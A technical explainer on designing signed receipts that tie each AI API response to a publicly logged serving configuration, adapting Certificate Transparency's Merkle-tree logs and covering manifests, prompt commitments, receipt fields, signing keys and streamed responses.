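# Signed receipts that link each AI response to a logged serving configuration

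## What signed receipts are and how Certificate Transparency works

A signed receipt is data that an AI provider attaches to each response from its model. It identifies the serving configuration, which is everything that shaped the response apart from the user's request: the model's weights and the numerical precision they run at (quantization), the system prompt, the templates, the sampling settings, the filters and the routing rules. The receipt also links to an entry for that configuration in a log, an append-only list that anyone can read. The provider signs the whole receipt, so it is hard for the provider to deny later that it issued it. The design borrows from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Google engineers Laurie, Langley and Kasper described that system in *Certificate Transparency* (2013).

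Suppose a developer at an insurance company runs software that sends claims to a model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. One summary comes back with an exclusion missing, though the same software handled the same kind of claim correctly last month. The developer needs to know which configuration the provider says produced the summary, and whether that configuration is on a public record that the provider can't quietly replace. An API response today partly answers the first question but gives no information about the second.

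### What APIs return today

Some fields in an API response describe how the provider served the request. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's text interfaces, lists an ID, a creation time, a model name and a service tier among the response fields. The service tier is the class of processing OpenAI used for the request, which can differ from the one the user asked for. The system fingerprint field comes closest to identifying a serving configuration. OpenAI says it represents "the backend configuration that the model runs with", and developers could monitor it for backend changes that might alter their outputs. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and the page's example response omits it.

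The example in Anthropic's *Create a Message* includes a model name, service tier, speed setting and processing region. The sample response in Google's newer interface, the *Gemini Interactions API*, includes an ID, model name, timestamps, status and token counts, with optional fields for the service tier, system instruction and generation settings. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* defines fields for the model version, creation time, response ID and the type of traffic quota the request used.

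None of these references lists a signature over the response that a user could check. According to Anthropic's *Crear un mensaje*, a Spanish-language edition of the same reference, Anthropic does sign compaction blocks (summaries that stand in for earlier conversation), and the API rejects a block if the client sends it back altered. This protects the API against edited summaries but gives the insurance developer no evidence to show anyone.

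Without a signature, a developer can't prove to a third party what the provider sent. An encrypted connection protects the fields in transit, so the developer can be fairly confident on receiving them that they came from the provider. But both ends of the connection hold the same session keys, so a saved copy isn't proof, since the developer could have typed in the model name afterwards. In a dispute, the provider can say the copy is wrong or produce internal records with a different value, and an outsider can't tell which account is true. This also hurts honest providers, because they can't disprove a forged screenshot.

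Even an accurate model name would leave out most of the configuration. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the weights behind a model ID stay fixed for as long as the ID exists, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under that ID. It adds that such a change is the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave differently. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change", and it also offers "latest" names that it repoints with every new release.

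*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) examines how much an outsider can learn from this metadata. It scores nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven hosting services that serve other companies' models, using only current and archived documentation, terms of service and ordinary API calls. All nine companies expose versioned identifiers. Five document an identifier that a user can pin to a fixed snapshot of the model, and two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently stands for. None of the nine lets an outsider trace a response to the system the company tested for its safety report, and none discloses in its responses which route a request took. Abraham and Bucknall call the model field "provider-asserted".

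One person did the scoring and a co-author audited the evidence, so small differences between the companies' totals deserve some scepticism. The zeros seem more reliable because, wherever every company scored zero, Abraham and Bucknall searched documentation, archived pages and software references for counterexamples. Anthropic came closest to being one. It names a fixed, callable snapshot in its safety documentation but offers no way to verify that this snapshot answers a given call. At the other extreme, the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat in service for nineteen months while the system behind it went through ten documented releases.

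Abraham and Bucknall also found one service with a much better identifier, the hosting company Replicate. It labels each deployed version with a content hash, a fingerprint that changes whenever the content changes, and keeps old versions available under their hashes. Abraham and Bucknall treat this as proof that binding a name to an exact artifact is practical, which seems right. Users still have to trust Replicate that the version with that hash produced the response.

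### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the function that Certificate Transparency began with, always produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same output, changing one letter gives a completely different output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A provider can therefore publish the hash of a system prompt without publishing the prompt. If the provider reveals the prompt later, anyone can hash it and check whether the result matches the published hash.

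Digital signatures use a pair of linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If someone alters the message, the check fails. A valid signature on a receipt therefore lets third parties verify that the provider made the claim in it, which a copied model name can't do, although a provider can still sign a false claim.

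A Merkle tree is a way to summarize a long list in a single hash. The log operator hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes together in pairs, then pairs up the results, and continues until one hash remains, the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the later revision of the protocol, use a list of seven entries as their example. With the entries numbered from 0 to 6, and each node labelled by the entries beneath it, the tree looks like this:

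```
                  root
               /        \
            0-3          4-6
           /   \        /   \
        0-1     2-3   4-5    6
        / \     / \   / \
       0   1   2   3 4   5
```

Changing any entry changes the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed pair, called the tree head, represents the state of the whole log at one moment and takes up well under a kilobyte.

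The tree allows two kinds of short proof. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree with a given root. For entry 3, it consists of the hashes of entry 2, the pair 0-1 and the group 4-6, which are all a reader who has entry 3 needs to recompute the root. The proof grows very slowly with the log, so even with a million entries, the proof for one entry needs at most 20 hashes. Before hashing, the log puts one byte in front of an entry and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes, which stops anyone from passing off an inner node of the tree as an entry.

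A consistency proof shows that a later tree only added entries to an earlier one. Suppose a reader saved the tree head when the log had four entries, and the log now has seven. The old root is the node 0-3, so the reader needs only the hash of 4-6 to confirm that the new root contains the old tree unchanged. If the operator had since rewritten entry 2, no such proof would exist.

### How Certificate Transparency works

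A website certificate is a signed file in which a certificate authority, an organization that browsers trust, states that a certain public key belongs to a certain domain. Browsers use it to distinguish a bank's real website, for example, from an impostor's. By mistake or after a break-in, an authority can issue a certificate that the domain's owner never requested, and the owner may never find out. Certificate Transparency puts the certificate where the owner can find it and ask for its revocation, but doesn't prevent the authority from issuing it.

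The process starts when someone submits a certificate to a log. Anyone can do this, but the designers expected certificate authorities to submit most certificates. An authority can also submit a preliminary version before it issues the real certificate. To prevent people from filling it with junk, the log accepts only certificates that trace back to an authority on its published list.

The log must reply immediately with a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a short statement of the log's identity and the time in milliseconds, with a signature that also covers the certificate. Logs add new entries in batches, and the SCT lets the certificate go into use before the next batch. In effect, the log operator promises to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed time, the maximum merge delay. A bad certificate can be in use for that long before anyone watching the log can see it. Laurie and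 colleagues give no figure for the delay.

After adding the batch to the log, the operator signs a new tree head. If nothing arrives during a merge-delay period, the operator signs the old root again with a fresh timestamp, so readers can always get a tree head no older than that period.

The website presents the SCT to every browser that connects. The authority can embed the SCT in the certificate, in which case the website's software generally needs no changes. The 2013 specification by Laurie and colleagues requires browsers to reject any certificate that arrives without a valid SCT. This gives everyone else a reason to take part, because certificates from an authority that skips the logs won't work. To check an SCT, the browser verifies the log's signature with a public key it already has, so it doesn't need to contact the log.

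Other parties do the heavier checks later. Monitors download each new entry, rebuild the tree and compare the result with the signed tree head, while domain owners search the entries for their own names. After the merge delay has passed, auditors request an inclusion proof from the log for a given SCT. If the log cannot provide one, the SCT is signed evidence that the certificate was not added as promised.

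An operator can also cheat more subtly by presenting a split view, in which different people see different histories of the log. Each history can pass every proof by itself. Readers discover the split only when they compare what they were shown, for instance by exchanging tree heads (engineers call this gossip), and find two heads from the same log that no consistency proof can reconcile. "Certificate Transparency" (Laurie et al., 2013) describes the logs as "untrusted" and leaves gossip to a separate document. "Certificate Transparency Version 2.0" (Laurie et al.) is more cautious. It says that a log showing inconsistent views can get around the auditing, so clients have to treat each log as a trusted third party, and it again leaves the remedy outside the specification. A log for AI configurations built on the same plan would have the same problem.

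### From certificates to configurations

The tree's entries don't have to be certificates. Laurie and colleagues note in version 2.0 that the same mechanism could log any binary data, given some rule about what to accept. For AI, the natural choice is to log configuration entries, each of which describes one serving configuration or commits to it by hash, and to accept only entries that a known provider has signed. No standard defines the correspondence below, which comes from matching the roles in the two systems.

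| Certificate Transparency | Receipts for AI responses |
|---|---|
| Certificate | Configuration entry |
| Certificate authority that submits the certificate | Provider that submits the entry |
| SCT | Receipt |
| Website that presents the SCT | Provider's API that sends the receipt |
| Browser that requires an SCT | API client or app that requires a receipt |
| Domain owner who searches the log | Customer, researcher or regulator who watches for new entries |

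The comparison is weakest in the last row. Domain owners know which certificates they requested, so they can spot any others at once, but nobody outside the provider knows which configurations are supposed to exist. An outsider who watches the log can see that something changed on Monday night, which the insurance developer would be glad to know, but neither of them can tell from the log alone whether the change was bad.

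A log signs an SCT once for a certificate, and the website reuses it for every visitor until the certificate expires. A provider, by contrast, signs a new receipt for every response, so signing adds computation and delay to each request. Each receipt is also specific to one exchange, so two users of an API will hold different receipts even if the same configuration served them both. To check whether it did, they have to compare the log details inside the receipts.

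The other correction concerns who signs. The log operator signs the SCT, so the browser gets a signature from a party other than the website it is deciding whether to trust. The provider signs the receipt and only cites the log, by naming a configuration entry and a tree head. A careless or dishonest provider could cite an entry that isn't in the log, so the client needs an inclusion proof, or some other way to look the entry up, before it can put much trust in the citation. When a provider submits a configuration entry, the log may return a timestamp of its own, which would be the true cryptographic counterpart of the SCT. The receipt takes the SCT's role as the signed statement presented to the user. If the provider also runs the log, every signature the user sees comes from the same company.

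Providers have an advantage over certificate authorities because they can log a configuration before serving the first response from it. The receipt can then come with a proof that the entry is already in the log, whereas an SCT on its own is only a promise to add the certificate in the next batch. Version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency also lets a website send an inclusion proof along with the SCT.

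As of December 2026, this is still a design, and no published standard or deployed service combines a signature on each response with a public log of serving configurations. In the nearest proposals, from 2026, the provider signs responses, but the log is left for a later version. Some platforms and serving systems already document fields for some of the information a receipt would contain. In *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, Schmalbach (2026) compared the documentation of eight of them in April and found fields such as the tier that handled a request or the model that stepped in after a failure, but no portable record of the full route of a single answer.

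The part of Certificate Transparency that is furthest from having an equivalent for AI receipts is probably the browser's role. Certificate Transparency could rely on browsers because they sit between websites and their visitors, and a browser maker can reject a certificate without the website's permission. The obvious place to reject AI responses that lack receipts is the client libraries developers use to call models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish the libraries for their own models, so each company would control the software that enforces the rule against it.

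## Deciding what the receipt contains

A provider sends a receipt with every response, so the receipt has to be small. The serving configuration is too large to include, since the weights alone can fill hundreds of gigabytes. The provider therefore describes the configuration once, in the log, and each receipt contains only a short pointer to that entry and a few values specific to that exchange. The design below draws on proposals from 2026 where possible and fills the gaps with choices based on what the insurance developer needs to prove.

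### One hash for a whole configuration

The log entry must record everything that could change a response, and Abraham and Bucknall provide a useful checklist. A provider can change the weights through further training, replace the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it, or store the weights at lower precision. It can also change the system prompt, the safety classifiers, the documents and tools available to the model, the routing policy, the computation allowed for each answer, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads. A company's chatbot can also behave differently from its API, or switch models in the middle of a session. Abraham and Bucknall note that governance rules focus mostly on the weights, while many of the changes are to other parts of the system.

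The provider can list every component of the configuration with its hash in a short file, called a manifest, and log that file. The manifest's hash then represents the whole configuration, because a change to any component changes that component's hash and therefore the manifest's hash.

Two existing formats already do part of this. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, a draft format for receipts from models running in protected hardware, lets a provider compute the model's hash from a manifest of the weights, tokenizer and configuration files. Gensyn's *Receipts*, the documentation for a tool that reruns model outputs to check them, describes a single hash computed over six others. They cover the model revision, the configuration file, the prompt, the tool definitions, the generation settings and the output. A manifest for a full serving configuration could look like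 this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

```
{
  "provider":         "provider.example",
  "model":            "example-model-2026-11-03",
  "weights":          "sha256:7d1f...88c2",
  "tokenizer":        "sha256:0b9e...f141",
  "number_format":    "fp8",
  "serving_software": "sha256:c47a...2e09",
  "system_prompt":    "salted-sha256:e83a...905f",
  "chat_template":    "sha256:19d0...b7e6",
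  "sampling_default": {"temperature": 1, "top_p": 0.95},
  "input_filter":     "sha256:f2c8...4a13",
  "output_filter":    "sha256:66b1...d05d",
  "routing_rules":    "salted-sha256:3e57...ac90"
}
```

Publishing the manifest as well as its hash takes little extra effort and lets the developer compare this month's log entry with last month's. The developer can then see that the weights stayed the same while the output filter changed, which is probably the first thing anyone investigating the missing exclusion would want to know.

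The provider and the reader must turn the manifest into exactly the same bytes before they hash it. Programs may order the fields differently, add spaces, or write 1.0 instead of 1, and each variant has a different hash. The manifest therefore needs rules similar to those in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), a draft format for recording whether a request was allowed or blocked. The format sorts the fields, removes the spaces and writes whole numbers without a decimal point. It also rejects any receipt in which a field name occurs twice, since programs disagree about which copy counts.

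Some components vary from user to user. A chat app may insert the date or the user's name into its system prompt, and if every filled-in prompt counted as a new configuration, the log would grow as fast as the traffic. So the manifest should commit to the template with its blanks unfilled. Settings that the developer chooses, such as the temperature (how random the model's choice of words is), are part of the request, which the receipt also covers. Committing only to the template leaves a small gap, because neither hash covers what the provider writes into the blanks. A provider could hide an instruction in the space for the user's name, so the template should also limit what each blank can contain.

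Tsyrulnikov warns that although the hash of the weights identifies the files, the running model can differ numerically because of quantization or other methods of speeding it up. The manifest above therefore has separate lines for the number format and the serving software.

### Committing to a secret system prompt

Many providers keep their system prompts secret, and a plain hash would protect a prompt poorly because anyone could hash a guess and compare. Users sometimes get a model to recite its system prompt, and a public hash would let them confirm that the recitation was exact.

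The remedy is to add a salt, a long random value that the provider keeps to itself:

commitment = SHA-256(salt ‖ system prompt)

The symbol ‖ means that the prompt follows directly after the salt. Cryptographers call the resulting hash a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper on cryptographic certification of models, gives two properties a commitment needs: hiding, which means it leaks nothing about the message, and binding, which means nobody can feasibly open it to two different messages. The 32-byte salt hides the prompt, because someone who guesses the prompt correctly would also need the salt to confirm the guess. The hash function makes the commitment binding, because to substitute a more presentable prompt later, the provider would have to find another salt-prompt pair with the same SHA-256 hash.

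To disclose the prompt, the provider hands over the prompt and the salt, and the recipient recomputes the hash. The provider can do this privately for a court or a regulator, or publish both when it retires the prompt. Each new prompt needs a new salt, because disclosing an old prompt would otherwise reveal the salt that protects the current one. While the prompt stays the same, the provider should keep the same salt, so that the line in the manifest also stays the same and outsiders can see that the prompt hasn't changed.

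Outsiders can learn very little from a commitment until the provider opens it, and a provider that says it has lost the salt can't open it. Customers who care about this would be wise to cover salt storage in their contracts.

### Pointing to the log

A receipt can link to a log entry through a promise, a reference or a full proof. These options differ in how much the client can check immediately.

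A signed certificate timestamp (SCT) is a promise to add a certificate to a log's tree. It has no root hash because the certificate may not be in the tree yet, so someone has to check later that it was added.

A reference contains an entry's hash and index, plus the size and root hash of a tree that already includes it. The client can look the entry up, and if it isn't there, the provider has signed a false statement. A full inclusion proof adds the hashes that connect the entry to the root, so a client with the signed tree head can check that the entry is in the tree without contacting anyone. The Go package *proof* (2026) bundles the index, these hashes and the signed tree head into one object.

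AI providers are in an easier position than certificate authorities because one configuration serves many responses. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented DeepSeek releases over nineteen months, or about one every two months. Changes to prompts, filters and routing are surely more frequent. But even under the deliberately pessimistic assumption that a provider makes 1,000 changes a day across all its models and regions while sending 100 million responses, it would add only one log entry for every 100,000 responses. If logging took a minute, it would delay each rollout by a minute without delaying any responses, and nobody would have to rely on a promise to log the configuration later.

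At least one newer specification for certificate logs, *static ct api*, requires every signed certificate timestamp (SCT) to include the entry's index, so the log operator has to assign the entry its place in the log before returning the SCT. The specification describes this as a deliberate push towards a merge delay of zero.

A promise to log an entry later is still useful in an emergency. Suppose a provider discovers that a certain phrase makes its model reveal other customers' data, and the log is down. Waiting for the log before deploying a fix would prolong the leak, and serving without receipts would get clients used to accepting responses without them. The provider can issue receipts that contain the hash of the new entry and a signed promise to log it by a stated time, and clients can save these and check them later. If the log is running but slow, its operator can sign the promise,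 as with an SCT, making a second party answerable for it.

Providers can avoid much of this by logging likely emergency configurations in advance, such as the current model with a stricter filter, so that switching to one needs no new log entry. Promises should then be rare enough that a provider relying on them every week would stand out.

The remaining choice is between a reference and a full proof. Every response served under the same entry and tree head has the same proof, which is at most 16 hashes for a log with about 48,000 entries. A client that calls the API all day would receive the same hashes thousands of times, so it makes more sense to put a reference in each receipt and let the client get the proof once. The provider is a better source for the proof than the log. In version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency, Laurie and colleagues warn that a browser that requests a proof from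 a log reveals which website it has been talking to. They prefer websites to send the proofs themselves, which also reduces the load on the logs.

The developer should save the proof with any receipt that might be needed later, because the log may close. Laurie and colleagues advise operators who close a certificate log to keep it readable until its certificates have expired or appear in other logs. Configuration entries have no expiry date, and a dispute over an insurance claim can start years after the response.

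### What the published formats include

Tsyrulnikov's format and the seal in Flores's *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (2026) are both Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the organization behind many internet standards and that expire after six months. Flores's seal adapts the signatures that mail servers use to show which domain sent a message. Invariant Systems' *Inference Receipts* (2026) describes chained receipts that need no special hardware. In the table, "not listed" means Invariant Systems doesn't mention the item in its summary of the format.

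| | Tsyrulnikov (AIR) | Flores (AIRP) | Invariant Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and hash | Name | Model identity |
| System prompt | Left for later | No field | Not listed |
| Sampling settings | Left for later | No field | Yes |
| Request | Hash | Hash | Not listed |
| Response | Hash | Signature covers the exact bytes | Output tokens |
| Time | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Client nonce | Optional | Yes, if the client sends one | Not listed |
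| Signature | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Public log | Left for later | Left for later | None deployed |

Both drafts leave logging for later, and neither proposed log would hold configurations. Tsyrulnikov suggests that a later version could submit the receipts themselves to a public log. An outside party would then record when each receipt arrived, but the log would grow with every response, and Tsyrulnikov concedes that it couldn't reveal a receipt that the provider never submitted. Flores would log the register, a signed list of each provider's keys, approved addresses and models, so that a provider can't quietly rewrite its own record after a dispute begins.

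The first version of Invariant Systems' paper, from March, compared its approach to Certificate Transparency and argued that outside auditors could detect any deviation by a provider. The narrower May version assumes an honest provider and disclaims both a working public log and the ability to rerun outputs identically on any hardware. This correction looks right, because without a log or a reliable rerun, an auditor has little way to catch a dishonest provider.

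Tsyrulnikov's most useful contribution is probably a classification of AIR's 18 fields by how far a reader can check them. Twelve, including the model's name, the time and the memory used, are self-asserted, meaning that only the signer's word supports them. Four are externally corroborable: a reader with the right data to compare them with can confirm the nonce, the request hash, the response hash and the model hash. The remaining two, which describe the protected hardware, are attestation-corroborable. A reader can rely on them only after obtaining and checking a hardware attestation, which is a statement, signed with a processor's built-in key, about which software is running in a protected environment. Until then they are also self-asserted, even though they look like evidence from the hardware.

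By this classification, a receipt's log fields are externally corroborable, since anyone can look up the entry and the root. But the lookup confirms only that the configuration is on the public record. The developer cares most about the claim that this configuration produced this response, and that claim is self-asserted. AIR's model hash has the same weakness. A match shows that the provider cited the right model, but Tsyrulnikov states that it doesn't prove that this model ran.

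The classification also gives a reason to leave some fields out. AIR has a field for the security mode, but Tsyrulnikov forbids readers to count it in a receipt's favour. Early work on the standard that AIR builds on had a similar field for a device's security level, which the working group removed because a security level reported by the device itself proves nothing. For compatibility, Chueayen's format keeps a field for the euros saved by blocking a request, with a warning that it doesn't prove any savings. A field such as "safety tested: yes" would invite the same kind of misreading.

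### What each field prevents

The version comes first and determines the list of fields, their meaning and the signature algorithm. Without it, an attacker could pass off a receipt as one in a different format, where the fields mean something else, or get the client to check the signature with a weaker algorithm. Chueayen has the client take the algorithm from the version, while Flores has it take the algorithm from the key it already holds. Either seems safe, as long as the client ignores any separate algorithm field that the sender can set. Chueayen and Tsyrulnikov also have clients reject receipts with unknown fields, so adding a field requires a new version.

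The log identifier prevents a mix-up between logs. A provider may use two logs, or move from one to another, and each can have its own entry number 48,213.

The receipt includes the hash of the configuration entry, which fixes the entry's contents. If the receipt had only the entry's number, a dishonest log operator could show the developer one manifest at that position and a regulator another, and the receipt would match both.

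The entry index makes the entry easy to find. Finding it by hash requires a search service. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, which announces a new version of a public log for software signatures, reports that the project removed its best-effort search index. The entry index also determines the order in which the client combines the hashes of an inclusion proof. If the provider goes back to an earlier configuration and logs it again, two entries will have the same hash, and only their indexes will distinguish them.

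The tree size and root hash record the state of the log that the provider relied on. They stop the provider from serving an unlogged configuration, logging it the next day and presenting the receipt as proof that it was logged all along, because no inclusion proof can connect the new entry to the older root. The receipt needs the root hash as well as the tree size because two versions of a log can have the same number of entries. If two customers' receipts cite a tree of 48,230 entries with different roots, either the log operator has shown a split view or the provider has cited a tree that doesn't exist. The receipt doesn't need the log operator's signature. In the layout shown in *tlog cosignature*, a tree head consists of the log's name, the number of entries and the root hash, followed by signatures, so a client can fetch the signed tree head once and compare those three values with each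 receipt.

The time helps the developer match a response to a rollout, but the provider chooses it. As Chueayen points out, a valid signature shows that the provider signed that time, not that it signed at that time. The root hash offers a partial check because a provider can't cite a tree before its entries exist, so a receipt dated June that cites a tree from July must be wrong. But a provider can still backdate a receipt by signing it today with an old date and an old tree head. Only an outside clock prevents this. Sigstore's clients get signed timestamps from a separate service, and the developer could do the same for the few receipts that matter.

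The client nonce is a random value that the client sends with its request and the provider copies into the receipt. It prevents replay, in which the provider or someone along the way answers with a saved response and its genuine old receipt. The request hash already limits replay to identical requests, but software that sends the same test claim every morning would still be vulnerable. Flores requires at least 128 random bits and has the client choose them, because a client can't tell whether a number the provider made up belongs to another exchange. A drawback is that shared caches stop working, since a cached answer's receipt contains another client's nonce. The nonce also helps only the client. Tsyrulnikov notes that an auditor who neither chose it nor saw it sent can't infer from it that the response was fresh.

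The request hash identifies the request the provider answered. Many companies reach models through an intermediary that can read their requests. Flores describes how an intermediary could replace the text, keep the nonce and return a response with a valid signature, so that the developer receives a signed answer to a request the company never sent. If the receipt includes the hash, the developer's software can compare it with a hash of the request it sent and detect the change. Flores treats a mismatch as something to report but not a reason to reject the response, since intermediaries often add instructions or documents openly. Flores also gives the simplest rule for what to hash, which is the request body as the provider receives it, after decompression and before any other processing. A short request is easy to guess from its hash, so the receipt can be sensitive.

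The response hash ties the receipt to the wording of the answer. Without it, the developer could attach a genuine receipt to an invented summary, or the provider could accuse the developer of doing so. The hash has to cover the exact bytes, because two programs that tidy up spaces differently would get different hashes from the same answer. If the provider streams the response, it can't finish computing the hash until the last word, so the hash belongs in the closing receipt, which the provider sends at the end. Tsyrulnikov cautions that the two hashes together identify an input and an output but don't prove that the model produced the output from the input.

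The signature covers every other field, so only the provider can make a valid receipt. The field list for Gensyn's receipts has hashes but no signature, so anyone could invent an output, compute matching hashes and pass the basic validity check. Only rerunning the model would expose the fake, and outsiders can do that with an open model but not with a closed one behind an API.

The receipt can omit the provider's public key. A forger can generate a new key pair, sign a false receipt and include the matching public key, and the signature will verify against that key. Chueayen's format includes the key but requires the client to compare it with one it already trusts. A simpler method is for the client to check the signature with the key it already holds for the company it meant to call.

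### A complete receipt

The insurance developer would receive this receipt with the summary. The values are again invented, and the long ones are shortened. The provider logged the manifest shown earlier as entry 48,213, and the log has since gained 16 entries. The signature covers the ten fields above it.

```
{
  "version":       "config-receipt/1",
  "log":           "log.example.org/ai-configurations",
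  "entry_hash":    "5c0e91...b3d7a4",
  "entry_index":   48213,
  "tree_size":     48230,
  "root_hash":     "a94f27...6103be",
  "time":          "2026-12-01T09:14:07Z",
  "nonce":         "d21b70...9fe845",
  "request_hash":  "38ac5d...07f1c9",
  "response_hash": "e6720b...4d98a2",
  "signature":     "91f3c6...5ab20e"
}
```

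## Issuing receipts for streamed and routed responses

A receipt is accurate only if the provider logged the configuration before using it and the server that signs the receipt is running that configuration. Streaming complicates signing because the server sends the start of a response before it has generated the rest. Gateways and routers complicate it further because several companies or models may have affected a single response.

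### From log entry to first receipt

Suppose the provider decides on Monday, 30 November, to deploy a stricter output filter that night. It would go through six steps:

1. The provider signs a manifest of the new configuration and submits it to the log.
2. It waits until the log operator signs a tree head that covers the new entry, then fetches an inclusion proof and checks it. Without this check, a failed submission could go unnoticed while thousands of receipts cite an entry that doesn't exist.
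3. Each server loads the components, hashes what it loaded and compares the hashes with the manifest.
4. The server generates a new key pair, and the provider signs a statement that lets this key sign receipts for this one entry until a stated date.
5. The provider starts sending user requests to the server. In a gradual rollout, old and new servers may run side by side for hours, and each cites its own entry.
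6. For each response, the server fills in the receipt and signs it.

The last three steps resemble a procedure that Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, sets out in another Internet-Draft. That draft has no public log, and it links the signing key to a hash of the weights. If the provider links the key to the configuration entry instead, a change to the prompt or a filter also requires a new authorization, which could look like this:

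```
{
  "version":     "key-authorization/1",
  "public_key":  "ed25519:6fb2...1c90",
  "entry_hash":  "5c0e91...b3d7a4",
  "not_before":  "2026-11-30T22:40:00Z",
  "not_after":   "2026-12-07T22:40:00Z",
  "signature":   "c8074e...e1d35b"
}
```

The client already holds a long-lived key for the provider. It uses that key once to check the authorization for the deployment's key, then checks receipts with the deployment's key until the authorization expires. Sharif recommends three levels of keys: a root key that lasts for years and is kept in tamper-resistant hardware, a key for each model family that lasts for months, and a key for each deployment that lasts for days or weeks.

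Short-lived keys limit the damage if a key is stolen. Under Flores's proposed rules, seals made with a retired key stay valid, but every seal made with a stolen key becomes invalid, because the thief can put any date on a new one. If a provider used a single key for all its servers, one break-in could void all its receipts. If it used a new key each week for each deployment, a stolen key would void at most one week of receipts from one deployment. Short-lived keys also limit how many receipts a provider can disown by falsely reporting a theft. Flores concedes that outsiders can't distinguish a false report from a true one.

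Tsyrulnikov adds that the key must sign only receipts. If a server also signed login tokens with it, for example, an attacker might obtain a signature for one purpose and use it for the other.

A provider could instead keep all the keys in one well-guarded signing service. But the service would have to rely on each server's report of its own configuration, and these reports can easily be wrong.

### How the label drifts from what is running

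The easiest way to fill in a receipt is to copy the log entry's hash from a settings file. Sooner or later this produces false receipts, even if nobody intends to deceive. For example, an engineer might edit the system prompt on the running servers to stop some bad behaviour but forget to update the settings file, and every receipt from then on would cite the old prompt.

Servers can avoid this by computing the hashes from the objects they actually use. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a startup program that checks the weights, tokenizer and configuration against the expected hashes, and lets the serving software load the model only if they match. The server in *Attestable Audit* (2026) hashes the weights it has loaded and includes the result in its hardware attestation, so the attestation identifies whichever weights were loaded. For receipts, refusing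 to start after a mismatch seems the better default. A typo in the manifest would keep a server offline, but that is easier to fix than a day of false receipts.

At two gigabytes a second, hashing 500 gigabytes of weights takes over four minutes, so a server can't do it for every response. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the result, but a startup check doesn't catch later changes. For large models, Sharif suggests hashing each layer separately and combining the hashes in a Merkle tree, which would let a server spread the work over many processors.

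The prompt, templates and settings are usually small enough for the server to hash again for every response. It can do this as it uses them and sign only if every hash matches the manifest. After Tuesday's edit, the server would immediately stop issuing receipts until the engineer logged the new prompt or, in an emergency, issued a signed promise to log it.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for cryptographic proofs that a model produced a given output, divides the configuration in the same way. It commits to the weights once and opens all the smaller parts in every proof. Two of its definitions would also improve a manifest. It defines the weights as the raw deployed bits, together with the scales needed to interpret them, so the hash describes the quantized model rather than the original. It also counts hidden injections, which are text the provider inserts without showing the user. *The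 Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) would add the rules that change a model's internal activations or word probabilities while it writes, and would have the provider sign and log every change to those rules. The manifest shown earlier would need a new line for these rules.

Caches can make a correct hash misleading. To save work, servers often keep the model's computed state for a system prompt and reuse it in later requests. If the provider changes the prompt but a server reuses the old state, the server hashes the new prompt while the model works from the old one. *AFiR* (Rotzin, 2026), a vendor's draft for signed receipts, has the server sign each piece of cached state when storing it and check the signature before reuse. A simpler safeguard is to include the hash of the configuration entry in the cache key, so that the server can't reuse state from an old configuration under a new one.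 This also works for caches of complete answers.

Fallback models are another common source of wrong labels. Schmalbach reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, can switch to another model when the first is down, over its rate limit or refuses the request. If every server shares one key and one label, the substitute's answer goes out under the main model's name. With a separate key for each deployment, the substitute's server cannot sign receipts for the main model's entry.

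These measures catch accidents, but they don't rule out deliberate substitution, because the provider writes the hashing software and could make it hash one model while running another.

### Opening and closing receipts

Chat apps usually show a response while the model is still writing it. The provider sends the HTTP headers first, then small events that each contain a few words. The headers are the natural place for a receipt, but the server can't sign the complete response until the model has written the last word. Holding everything back until then would deprive users of the benefit of streaming.

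In Flores's solution, the server signs twice. It sends a pre-seal in the headers, which covers the provider, the model name, the client's nonce and the request hash, but no content. It then sends a terminal seal in the last event before the end-of-stream marker, which covers the same fields plus the text it served. Flores avoids HTTP trailers, which are headers sent after the body, because the software that would check the seal often can't read them.

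For receipts that point to a log, the pre-seal becomes the opening receipt and the terminal seal becomes the closing receipt. The opening receipt can contain every field except the response hash, so a client can reject a response before showing any of it if the receipt lists the wrong configuration or was signed with a retired key. After that, the client only has to check the content, which it does with the closing receipt.

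Sending two receipts allows some attacks, and Flores has a rule against each. An attacker could combine the opening receipt of one exchange with the closing receipt of another, so the two must agree in every field they share except the signing time and the signature. The two kinds also start with different version labels, so nobody can pass off an opening receipt, whose signature doesn't cover the response, as a closing receipt. Only the end-of-stream marker may follow the closing receipt. Otherwise an attacker could wait for the client to verify the response and then append an unsigned sentence.

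The opening half is still largely untested. Flores's software builds the data for a pre-seal but doesn't yet sign or verify one. As of August 2026, Flores knew of no provider that signed its responses.

### Linking the chunks of a stream

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a different method, in which the server hashes each event, or chunk, and links the hashes into a chain. The chain starts from the request:

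```
chain_0 = SHA-256("AEX-STREAM-V1" ‖ r ‖ e)
H_i     = SHA-256("AEX-CHUNK-V1" ‖ i ‖ C_i)
chain_i = SHA-256(chain_(i-1) ‖ H_i)
```

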